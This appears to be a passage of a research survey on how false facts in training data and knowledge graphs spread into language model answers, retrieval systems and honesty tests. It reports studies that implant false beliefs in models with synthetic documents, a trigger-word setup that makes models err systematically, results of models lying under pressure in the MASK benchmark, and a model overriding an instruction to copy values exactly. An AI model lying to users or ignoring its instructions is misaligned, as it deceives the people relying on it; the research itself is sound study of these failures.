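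The calculation also assumes that the model learns the fact, which is doubtful with six mentions. A real model might learn neither birthplace and generate a third. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that even error-free training text leads to errors, and that after pretraining the hallucination rate should be at least the fraction of training facts that appear only once. Removing the false record would therefore prevent the model from learning the obscure composer's false birthplace from it, but the model might still hallucinate one.

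### Whether models average out errors

Training can average out independent errors, but an error copied into many texts can outnumber the correct value. A common objection is that training must average out the web's mistakes, since models trained on it answer most questions correctly. This is a good argument only when the mistakes are independent. Suppose ten texts give a person's year of birth and six are wrong. If six writers made separate mistakes, they probably gave six different years, and the true year leads with four mentions against one for each of the others. If all six copied the same wrong year, that year leads by six to four.

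In this example the true year wins only because the errors are divided, and a model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would get it right. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers beyond this effect. The experiments used small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and computed:

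share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong solutions)

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, however many kinds of error were possible. The table gives results for a model with 86 million parameters and for one with 3.08 billion, which Krestnikov tested on new problems:

| How the program chose the wrong solutions | 86 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
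| At random | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule, the same for every problem of a type | 49.3% | 49.3% |

The models modestly preferred the correct solution when the errors were random, but showed no preference when the errors followed a consistent rule. Comparing the correct solution with only the wrong solution that appeared in the training text makes the preference look much stronger. By that method, the smaller model favoured the correct solution to 87% of the problems with random errors.

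With four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone. Consistent errors had much more influence once they were in the majority. The model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when the false rule supplied 60% of the training solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

Krestnikov found the same weakness with ordinary text. A program consistently replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture preferred the original version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

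The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. In that case, the correct solution received 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov does not explain why, so it would be too strong to conclude that models never resist a consistent error. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

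These results may be too optimistic for facts about people and places. In mathematics, a model can learn a rule that leads from a problem to its correct solution, whereas random errors follow no such rule. A model cannot derive a composer's birthplace from a rule, so it has to memorize the true value in much the same way as a false one.

Extraction produces both random and systematic errors. A misread digit in one birth date is close to random, while a program that drops the end dates from club memberships makes the same mistake about many entities. A random error no longer behaves like noise once other databases and websites have copied it, because every copy supports the same wrong value.

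### Sources that look reliable

Models could still limit the damage if they gave more weight to reliable sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts and five in another style gave a different set. The researchers then measured which version the model found more probable:

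| Styles compared | Share of tests in which the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

In a separate test on the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper. For some of the people, they added texts that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people too, even though no added texts supported those claims. They also reversed the original preference for newspaper style by making nine out of ten added texts agree with the novels.

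This could be a problem for text made from knowledge graphs. Such text is usually plain and correctly spelled, and it mostly agrees with other sources. A model might learn to favour it and then accept its errors about obscure entities, for which there is little other text. Nobody seems to have tested this with real Wikidata sentences.

Other experiments have found that the apparent source matters less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that all supported the same false fact. It made little difference whether the documents named well-known institutions, invented ones or none. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because their sources contradicted each other, while these documents gave the model no rival source to prefer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models and found that repetition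 can also outweigh a source's credibility when the prompt contains conflicting statements.

### How deeply a model can learn a falsehood

Safety researchers sometimes train false facts into a model on purpose, for example to see how it behaves when it treats a test as real. Slocum and colleagues studied a method in which a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the false fact for granted. The researchers then train an existing model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

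The training sets contained 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, and the models typically began to give the false answer somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. This range does not show how many copies of an error would be harmful in pretraining, because the new documents made up half of a short final round of training, which gave them far more weight than a few web pages have among trillions of tokens. Most of them also contradicted something the model had already learned, whereas a false claim about an obscure person may not.

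For the more plausible facts, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents and repeat them more often without weakening the result. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions about the fact, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the fact, as in estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A false triple that a model has seen in only one sentence pattern might therefore produce a wrong answer to a direct question but have little effect on the model's other reasoning.

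The false beliefs were often hard to correct. Telling a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense only slightly lowered the rate of false answers. Most of the false facts also persisted through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning did not consistently help either. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

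Plausibility made a large difference. Models trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could recognize it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to the false answer before training explained close to 60% of the variation in most measures of success. This is worrying for knowledge graphs because many extraction errors are plausible, such as recording a book's author as its editor.

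The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models with a probe, a simple program that learns to separate true from false statements using the numbers a model computes internally. In a strict test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified most of the 20 implanted falsehoods. It could not tell the others from real knowledge, and these included all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

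More recent work supports the finding that training creates persistent false beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and compared them with a single model trained to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. The 25 versions kept to their false facts more often when a user challenged them, but they also became worse at telling real entities from invented ones.

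An accidental error will usually have a weaker effect than these experiments suggest. Slocum and colleagues found that clear, consistent support across documents mattered, and their documents gave background and explanations for each false fact. A false triple normally reaches a model as a bare sentence or a value in a table.

### Tracing an error into a deployed model

No published study appears to have traced a specific knowledge graph error through training into the answers of a deployed language model. The experiments suggest that such cases are likely, but they use invented facts, artificial errors or models trained for the purpose.

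In the closest documented case, software that digitized scientific papers from the 1950s merged words from neighbouring columns and produced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", according to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*. Decades later, the phrase appeared in new papers, apparently through a translation mistake. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre whose members investigated the case, the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look alike, and the phrase had appeared in 22 papers by 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures involving AI, lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 among the models that could reproduce the phrase.

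This is good evidence that a software error can persist in training text and reappear in commercial models. But the error was in running text and never passed through a knowledge graph. Its route into the models is also an inference, and the database lists Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, only as a possible source.

*HALoGEN* (2025) searches training collections more systematically for the facts behind models' false statements. It groups these statements by whether the training text contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. The second group also includes cases where the text was true but became misleading out of context, such as a club membership without its dates. Finding a false statement in the training text does not prove that it caused the model's answer, especially if the correct fact was there too. It also does not show whether the statement originally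 came from a knowledge graph.

With an open model, researchers could run a direct test by identifying a set of false triples, finding the training documents that repeat them, and training the model with and without those documents. Kandpal and colleagues have already run an equivalent test with documents that support correct answers.

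## How errors pass through retrieval into answers

A language model usually learns a false claim only after it appears many times in the training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a false triple can produce a wrong answer the first time the system retrieves it. An error about an obscure composer can therefore reach a user who asks about that composer, even if no model would memorize the error. But several steps lie between the documents and the answer, and some can stop errors as well as cause them.

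### From documents to an answer

Graph-based retrieval systems differ in detail, but most follow a similar sequence. Suppose a user asks where the company that designed the iPhone 13's chip has its headquarters. The answer depends on three triples, which Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, use to illustrate a broken chain:

- (iPhone 13, powered by, A15 Bionic)
- (A15 Bionic, designed by, Apple Inc.)
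- (Apple Inc., headquartered in, Cupertino)

The system first splits the documents into short passages, and a bad split can hide a fact before extraction begins. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ordinary retrieval. One split cut off the sentence stating that a holiday company had introduced an online booking platform, and the model answered that the documents did not specify the platform. In another case, a passage about typhoons called the Philippines only "the country", so the search program missed it.

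A language model then extracts triples from each passage. If it misses the triple about the chip's designer, the graph has no route from the phone to Cupertino. If it records the wrong designer, the route leads to another company's headquarters. A triple can also be too vague. Ma and colleagues describe how a sentence about Jeremy Renner's Academy Award nomination became a triple in which he was only "associated with" the award, so a system using it could not tell whether he was a nominee or a winner. *ReMindRAG* (2025) notes that when a passage refers to an entity only by a pronoun, the graph typically has no direct link between the passage and the entity.

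Next, the system merges different names for the same entity, such as "Apple" and "Apple Inc." If it fails to merge them, the chain breaks as if a triple were missing. *Less is More* (2025) gives a proof that without any merging, graph-based retrieval reduces to ordinary retrieval, because its advantage comes from the connections that merging creates. A wrong merge can make true triples misleading. If the system merged Apple Inc. with Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, the combined entity would have headquarters in both Cupertino and London. The extractor would have gotten both triples right, so a filter that compared each one with its source passage would keep them.

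Some systems, including Microsoft's GraphRAG, also divide the graph into groups of closely connected entities and have a language model summarize each group. Summaries of small groups feed into summaries of larger ones, so a false triple can affect summaries at several levels. A missing triple can leave an entity out of the group it belongs to, and wrongly merging Apple Inc. with Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, could put phones and the Beatles in the same summary.

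To answer a question, the system looks for matching entities and predicates in the graph. This search can fail even if every triple is true. *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which airport to fly into for Rome. Freebase lists the airports under "nearby airports", so a program that looks for a predicate called "fly into" may not find them.

The system follows links from the matched entities to others, often for two or three steps. A false triple early in the chain changes where the next step starts. A wrongly merged entity lets the system move between unrelated subjects. A missing triple can lead to a false answer instead of no answer because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the ranking program still selects the best match among the candidates it has.

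Finally, a language model writes the answer. If it receives only triples, it can't detect that the extractor reversed a relation. If the system uses the triples only to find the original passages and then gives the model those passages, the model may receive the correct statement even though the triple was false.

The model can also misuse good evidence. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced how information moved through the layers of Llama 3 8B as it answered questions from retrieved passages. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. The incorrect answers involved shorter chains of internal steps and relied more heavily on a few words. The researchers suggest that the model had matched the surface wording of the question and the evidence without combining the facts.

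### How errors add up along a chain

If each triple in a graph is true with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the probability that a chain of *k* triples is wholly true is:

p = aᵏ

| Accuracy of the graph | 1 triple | 2 triples | 3 triples | 5 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 44% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

If a graph were 85% accurate, like the DBpedia sample, a three-link chain such as the one from the iPhone to Cupertino would contain at least one error 39% of the time. The same formula applies to missing triples. If an extractor finds 80% of the facts in its documents, the graph will contain all three links only 51% of the time.

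A graph's average accuracy can be the wrong number to put into the formula, because a question needs particular kinds of fact. In the *CERES* film data, cast members were 98% correct and release dates 41%, and the average was 85%. For a question that needs one of each, both facts are correct only 0.98 × 0.41 = 40% of the time, while using the average would give 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.

Errors also cluster, for example when an extractor handles one subject badly. Suppose that only 25% of the triples are true in one fifth of a graph, and that all the others are true. The graph is still 85% accurate. If every chain stays within one part, the share of three-triple chains that are wholly true is:

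0.8 × 1³ + 0.2 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.80

When errors cluster in one badly extracted subject, the overall share of entirely true chains rises from 61% to 80%. But users who ask about that subject get an entirely true chain less than 2% of the time.

Redundant paths also improve the odds. If a graph contains *m* separate chains that lead to the answer, the probability that at least one is wholly true is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

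If each chain has a 61% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 85% for two independent chains and 94% for three. Overlap reduces the benefit. The chance is 78% for two three-triple chains that share their first triple, and a second chain copied from the first adds nothing. A true chain also helps only if the system chooses it over a false one. In the test of ARK-V1, the graph held a path to the correct answer, but four models stopped at a different triple.

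These formulas describe the evidence, not the answers. A model may use its memory to correct a false link, or it may misread a true one, so researchers have to measure the effect on answers by experiment.

### What happens when researchers vary or damage a graph

Ma and colleagues had five language models build graphs from the same documents with the same prompt, and tested five retrieval systems on each graph. The table shows results for four of the systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, most of which require facts from more than one document. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

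| Model that built the graph | HippoRAG2 | GFM-RAG | NeuroPath | CS-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.8 | 28.5 | 34.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 46.5 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.6 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 70.4 | 66.2 | 70.6 |

HippoRAG2 scored nearly three times as high with the best graph as with the worst. The fifth system, LightRAG, scored below 30 with every graph. The score of CS-RAG, the team's own system, varied by only about four points.

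CS-RAG breaks a question into single links, such as (A15 Bionic, designed by, ?), and collects candidate triples for each. A ranking program scores the candidates, and the system converts the scores into probabilities *p* that add up to 1. It then computes an effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / Σp²

N is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 4 if four candidates are equally likely. CS-RAG follows the link only if N is no higher than a threshold, which was 2.0 for HotpotQA. That threshold guarantees that the top candidate has a probability of at least 50%, because Σp² cannot exceed the largest *p*. If N is higher, the system searches the original passages for that part of the question instead. Without this check, the score fell from 69.8 to 64.7 on the GPT-4o-mini graph and from 68.0 to 60.2 on the Qwen3 14B graph.

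The check tests whether a few candidates stand out, not whether they are true, so a false triple with no competitors gives an N of 1 and passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Much of CS-RAG's stability comes from avoiding bad graphs. It used the graph for 61.5% of the links in HotpotQA questions when GPT-4o-mini had built the graph, but for only 15.6% when the smallest model had. When CS-RAG does follow a triple, it gives the answering model the passage the triple came from instead of the triple. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need longer chains, a stricter threshold improved the answers by sending more links to text search. The score rose from 35.2 to 47.9 as the share of links that used the graph fell from 81% to 26%, but retrieval time rose from 3.3 to 8.8 seconds per question. On these questions, the graph seems to have saved time more than it improved answers.

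This caution hurts performance when the graph is good. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions are more regular, GFM-RAG scored 76.9 with GPT-4o-mini's graph and CS-RAG scored 71.0.

The team also deliberately damaged the GPT-4o-mini graphs. In some versions, they made triples false or vague, for example by changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris or making Mary Shelley the child of Percy Florence Shelley rather than his mother. In others, they deleted triples or removed details such as dates. Each eligible triple had a 10% to 50% chance of being selected, either across the whole graph or only within two links of the entities in the question.

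CS-RAG's scores stayed nearly level in every version. The other systems' scores fell as the damage increased, whether the triples were false or missing. They generally fell faster when the damage was close to the question, because more of it lay on the paths the systems needed.

This is good evidence that retrieval can tolerate extraction errors, but not that it can tolerate errors in the source. The researchers changed the triples and left the passages alone, so a system that returned to the text could still find the correct fact. If the passage had been wrong, the system would have retrieved the same error.

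True triples can also make answers worse if they are irrelevant. *MemGraphRAG* compares ordinary retrieval with several graph systems on medical questions. One of these systems, GFM-RAG, found more of the necessary evidence than ordinary retrieval (84.3% against 71.8%), but its evidence scored much lower for relevance (38.5% against 62.9%), and its answers were less accurate. The paper attributes this to extracting triples from each passage in isolation, which adds off-topic triples, leaves copies of one entity in disconnected parts of the graph, and creates contradictions. Some of the contradictory statements can't both be true, while others were true at different times or differ only in their level of detail.

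The system proposed in *MemGraphRAG* keeps a shared record of everything extracted so far. It uses a triple only if triples of that type have appeared often enough, and it settles contradictions by comparing the source passages. The frequency rule should remove much of the noise, but it could also discard a true fact of an unusual type and keep a mistake the extractor makes regularly.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

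A wrong answer can come from evidence that the system failed to fetch or from false evidence that it did fetch. Most analyses of retrieval errors cover only the first. Yu and colleagues classified the answers that their system, STEM, gave to questions from WebQSP, a set based on Freebase:

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System fetched the right evidence | 83.01% | 4.12% |
| System did not fetch the right evidence | 7.34% | 5.53% |

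Failed retrieval accompanied 57.3% of the wrong answers (5.53 out of 9.65). In the other 42.7%, the model had the right evidence. Yu and colleagues also attribute 16.4% of wrong answers to a bad search plan, but the four percentages behind that figure add up to 101.5%, so it is approximate.

When retrieval failed, the model still gave the correct answer 57% of the time (7.34 out of 12.87). The researchers attributed this largely to what the model had learned in training. Retrieval failures are therefore often harmless when the question is about something well known.

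"Right evidence" in this analysis means the path through Freebase that the question set specifies. If a triple on that path were false and the answer key contained the same error, a model that repeated it would be marked correct. Leung and colleagues' list of 16 error types also omits faults in the documents. Neither study measures how many wrong answers come from false evidence.

An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by reading the evidence the system fetched. If the evidence supports the wrong answer, the error was inherited. If it doesn't, the system missed a fact, or the model misread the evidence or hallucinated. The distinction affects the remedy, because a better search program misses fewer facts but also more reliably fetches false triples that match the question.

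### When evidence contradicts the model's memory

A false triple that reaches the model may conflict with something the model learned in training. If the model relies on what it learned, the error does not reach the answer. The same tendency produces wrong answers when the retrieved evidence is correct and what the model learned is out of date.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured this in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the memorized answer this often:

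| Type of fact | Memorized answer |
|---|---|
| Official language | 58% |
| Capital | 30% |
| Athlete's sport | 22% |
| Book's author | 18% |
| Company's headquarters | 7% |
| Company's founder | 7% |

The figures are low partly because some models had not memorized the correct answers. Several of the smaller ones could not name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt. Larger models gave memorized answers more often (rank correlation 0.53). Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of memorized answers by 20.9 percentage points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3 and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3. These results therefore make it hard to predict how the much larger commercial models of late 2026 would behave.

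When the researchers replaced the one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. This could be a problem for systems that turn triples into summaries, because a paragraph built around a false triple may persuade a model more than the triple alone.

The wording of the question mattered even more. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" shifted the rate of memorized answers by 95 points. A figure for how often a model adopts false evidence therefore means little without the exact prompt.

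*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models rely more on memory when a conflicting passage is less plausible. This offers limited protection against extraction errors, because many of them are plausible.

Sometimes a model corrects the evidence without being asked. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, models had to turn triples into sentences. Llama 4 Scout was instructed to preserve all values exactly, but when it received a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote the true one, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Such corrections make the text more accurate, but they hide the error in the graph from anyone who reads only the output.

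These corrections were exceptions. The models generally copied false triples, perhaps partly because they often failed to identify them as false. When the researchers asked the models to classify each set of triples as true, false or fictional, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The triples covered local Czech and Slovak knowledge, on which models are less accurate than on facts about world capitals.

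Turning documents into a graph may itself make a model more likely to accept their errors. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, gave two older models documents that contained false answers, either as text or as a graph built from the same text. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
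|---|---|---|
| No documents | 93% | 96% |
| False documents as text | 9% | 71% |
| The same documents as a graph, with similar instructions | 1% | 11% |
| The same documents as a graph, with instructions to use its own knowledge too | 24% | 35% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 71% to 11% when the text was converted to a graph, possibly because extraction removes surrounding details that would have made a false statement look doubtful. The last row is less reliable because GPT-4o-mini reportedly detected every error and corrected 86% of them, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 35%. The figures for text and for the graph with similar instructions don't have this problem.

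### Source labels and repetition

Retrieved evidence can also contradict itself, and then the model has to choose. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organizations. The tables in each pair differed in one value, and the sources named on them were made up. All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without, and most favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The models could not answer from memory because the subjects were invented, yet most seldom chose the option that the question could not be answered.

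Repetition reversed these preferences. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's table, even though both copies came from the same user. Preferences shifted by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with only about 6 points when the researchers named two users above a single copy. The models apparently responded more to the repeated text than to the number of sources behind it, a weakness that someone could exploit.

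A graph could reduce this bias by storing a repeated fact as one triple with a list of its sources. This is a guess, because Schuster and colleagues tested tables, not graphs. The system would also have to show the model the sources of each triple, which a bare triple doesn't include. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to respond to repeated tables as if each appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved most of the model's original preferences between sources.

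### Where graphs help despite their errors

The case for using a graph is strongest when an answer has to combine several documents. Amamou and colleagues also tested questions of this kind, with documents that contained the correct information. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the questions correctly from text and 87% from a graph. When 40% of the documents were unhelpful, its accuracy was 34% with text and up to 78% with a graph. GPT-4o-mini gained less from the graph, with its accuracy rising from 82% to 88% when all the documents were useful.

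Together with the results for false documents, this suggests that a graph helps a model use what the documents state, whether or not it is true. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (2025) also finds that graph evidence corrected some of a model's errors but led it to wrong answers on other questions that it had answered correctly without the graph. For 9.03% of questions, the model was wrong both with and without the graph.

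Several teams have tried to improve the graph itself, most simply by filtering it. In *Less is More*, a language model gives each triple a reliability score, and the system deletes those below a threshold. Such a filter can remove garbled triples, but it may miss plausible errors for the same reason the answering model does.

Restoring missing information to a knowledge graph can noticeably improve answers even when few triples are added. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) describes a system that recovers the original context of each triple and adds missing triples identified through questions. After one round, the graph had about 6% more links, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 48.1% to 55.5%. The recovered context may account for part of that gain.

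*AutoGraph-R1* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the extractor, rewarding it when the graph it builds leads to good answers. This raised average F1 scores by up to 4.39 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 2.97 points for one with 7 billion. The reward depends on whether the graph helps answer the training questions, so it does little to discourage false triples that are irrelevant to those questions.

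*EvoRAG* (2026) uses feedback on answers to adjust the graph after deployment. In a test with 5,000 questions and about a million triples, its average accuracy was 8.25% higher than that of three other systems. Each additional 10% of mistaken feedback lowered accuracy by less than 1%, because the system combines feedback from many questions. That protection is weaker for a triple that few people ask about, and a user who has to look up an obscure composer's birthplace is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

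## What inherited errors mean for model honesty

A model that repeats a false triple makes an inaccurate statement, but it is not necessarily dishonest. A statement is accurate if it is true. A model is honest, in the narrowest sense, if its statements match its beliefs, and it is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct.

Suppose a composer was born in Graz, but a database record gives Linz, and enough websites have copied the record for a model to learn Linz. The model's possible answers would rate as follows:

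| Answer | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Linz | No | Yes |
| Graz | Yes | No |
| Salzburg | No | No |

"Linz" is the only inherited error in the table and also the only honest answer, because the model believes it. A model that said "Graz" just to agree with a user would be saying something true that it did not believe.

The table omits calibration because calibration describes a set of answers, not a single one. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 950 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. All 50 wrong answers could still be inherited errors, and they would have the same 95% confidence as the right ones.

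### A test that separates honesty from accuracy

Developers have often presented tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model that simply knows more look more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that measures the two separately. It has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model extracts the value from each reply, and a program compares them:

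lie: S ≠ B

inaccuracy: B ≠ T

Here S is the statement under pressure, B is the belief shown by the neutral answers, and T is the truth. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief and the test does not count S as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 in 63.0%, and no model was openly honest in more than 46%. Many of the remaining replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The automated grading agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases, so the individual rates are approximate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that greater scale and capability do not guarantee honesty.

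Some later models score far better. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models tested. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. These scores may not be comparable, because the original MASK score is the share of examples without a lie, including evasions, while the Code World Model report counts only honest replies.

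A model with a perfect MASK score could still pass inherited errors on to users. If it wrongly answers "Linz" both when asked neutrally and when pressured, it is stating what it believes, so the error lowers only its accuracy score.

### Why inherited errors are harder to catch

Hallucinations can often be detected by repeating a question, because the answer changes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The changing answers showed that it was guessing, whereas a model that had learned "Linz" might give the same answer every time.

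Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this instability into a measure. Their program samples about ten answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Each *p* is the share of answers in one group. Ten answers of "Linz" give an entropy of 0, while ten answers split into groups of five, three and two give about 1.03. The measure had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

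Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supports this with a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers were slightly less consistent than right ones, but not by enough to identify them reliably.

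Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested four kinds of detector on two kinds of error. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. The table shows the range of AUROC values across four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
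| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. The lower scores of the other detectors are more informative. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors did not become rarer.

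Tan and colleagues did not trace where the self-consistent errors came from, and false training data is only one possible cause. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) produced confident errors without any false records by training small models on invented people whose surnames often predicted facts such as their birth city. The more strongly surnames predicted these facts, the harder the models' wrong answers were to detect. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations that models produced despite having learned the correct answer, and found that 9% to 43% of them were high-certainty. A confident, consistent error may therefore be either inherited from false training data or hallucinated.

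A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Combining classifiers trained on two models' internal activity improved detection, and when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This small overlap suggests that many of these errors did not come from widely copied text. Errors that did are more likely to be in both models' training data, so a second model is probably least useful for detecting the most widely copied errors.

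Checking citations has a similar weakness. An inherited error usually appears on a real page, so a reader who follows the link finds apparent confirmation.

### Incentives to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that common tests lead models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Of the ten popular evaluations the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

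The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model guessing a birthday at random should answer "I don't know". A model that is 95% confident in "Linz" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer, and it will lose nine points if the answer key is right. The proposal discourages guessing, but it cannot lower a model's high confidence in an error it has learned.

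The paper discusses errors in training data only briefly, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". It doesn't analyze them formally, but says they are likely to raise the error rate further. It also notes that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Many people have noticed and corrected those errors, unlike a wrong birthplace for an obscure composer.

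### What truth probes measure

Researchers train truth probes on statements labelled true or false. The probes are meant to detect signs of truth in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. If a model stated an error while still encoding the correct answer, a probe might find it.

This can work when the model has learned the correct answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful settings. But these models still answered correctly when "Bob" was absent. A model that has only learned "Linz" may have no correct answer for a probe to find.

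Errors in the labels are another problem. Suppose researchers train a probe on 1,000 statements labelled from a knowledge graph, and ten of the labels are wrong. The probe could fit the other 990 by tracking either the truth or the graph's content, but on the ten errors, training rewards it for following the graph. High accuracy on more statements from the same graph would not show which of the two the probe had learned to track.

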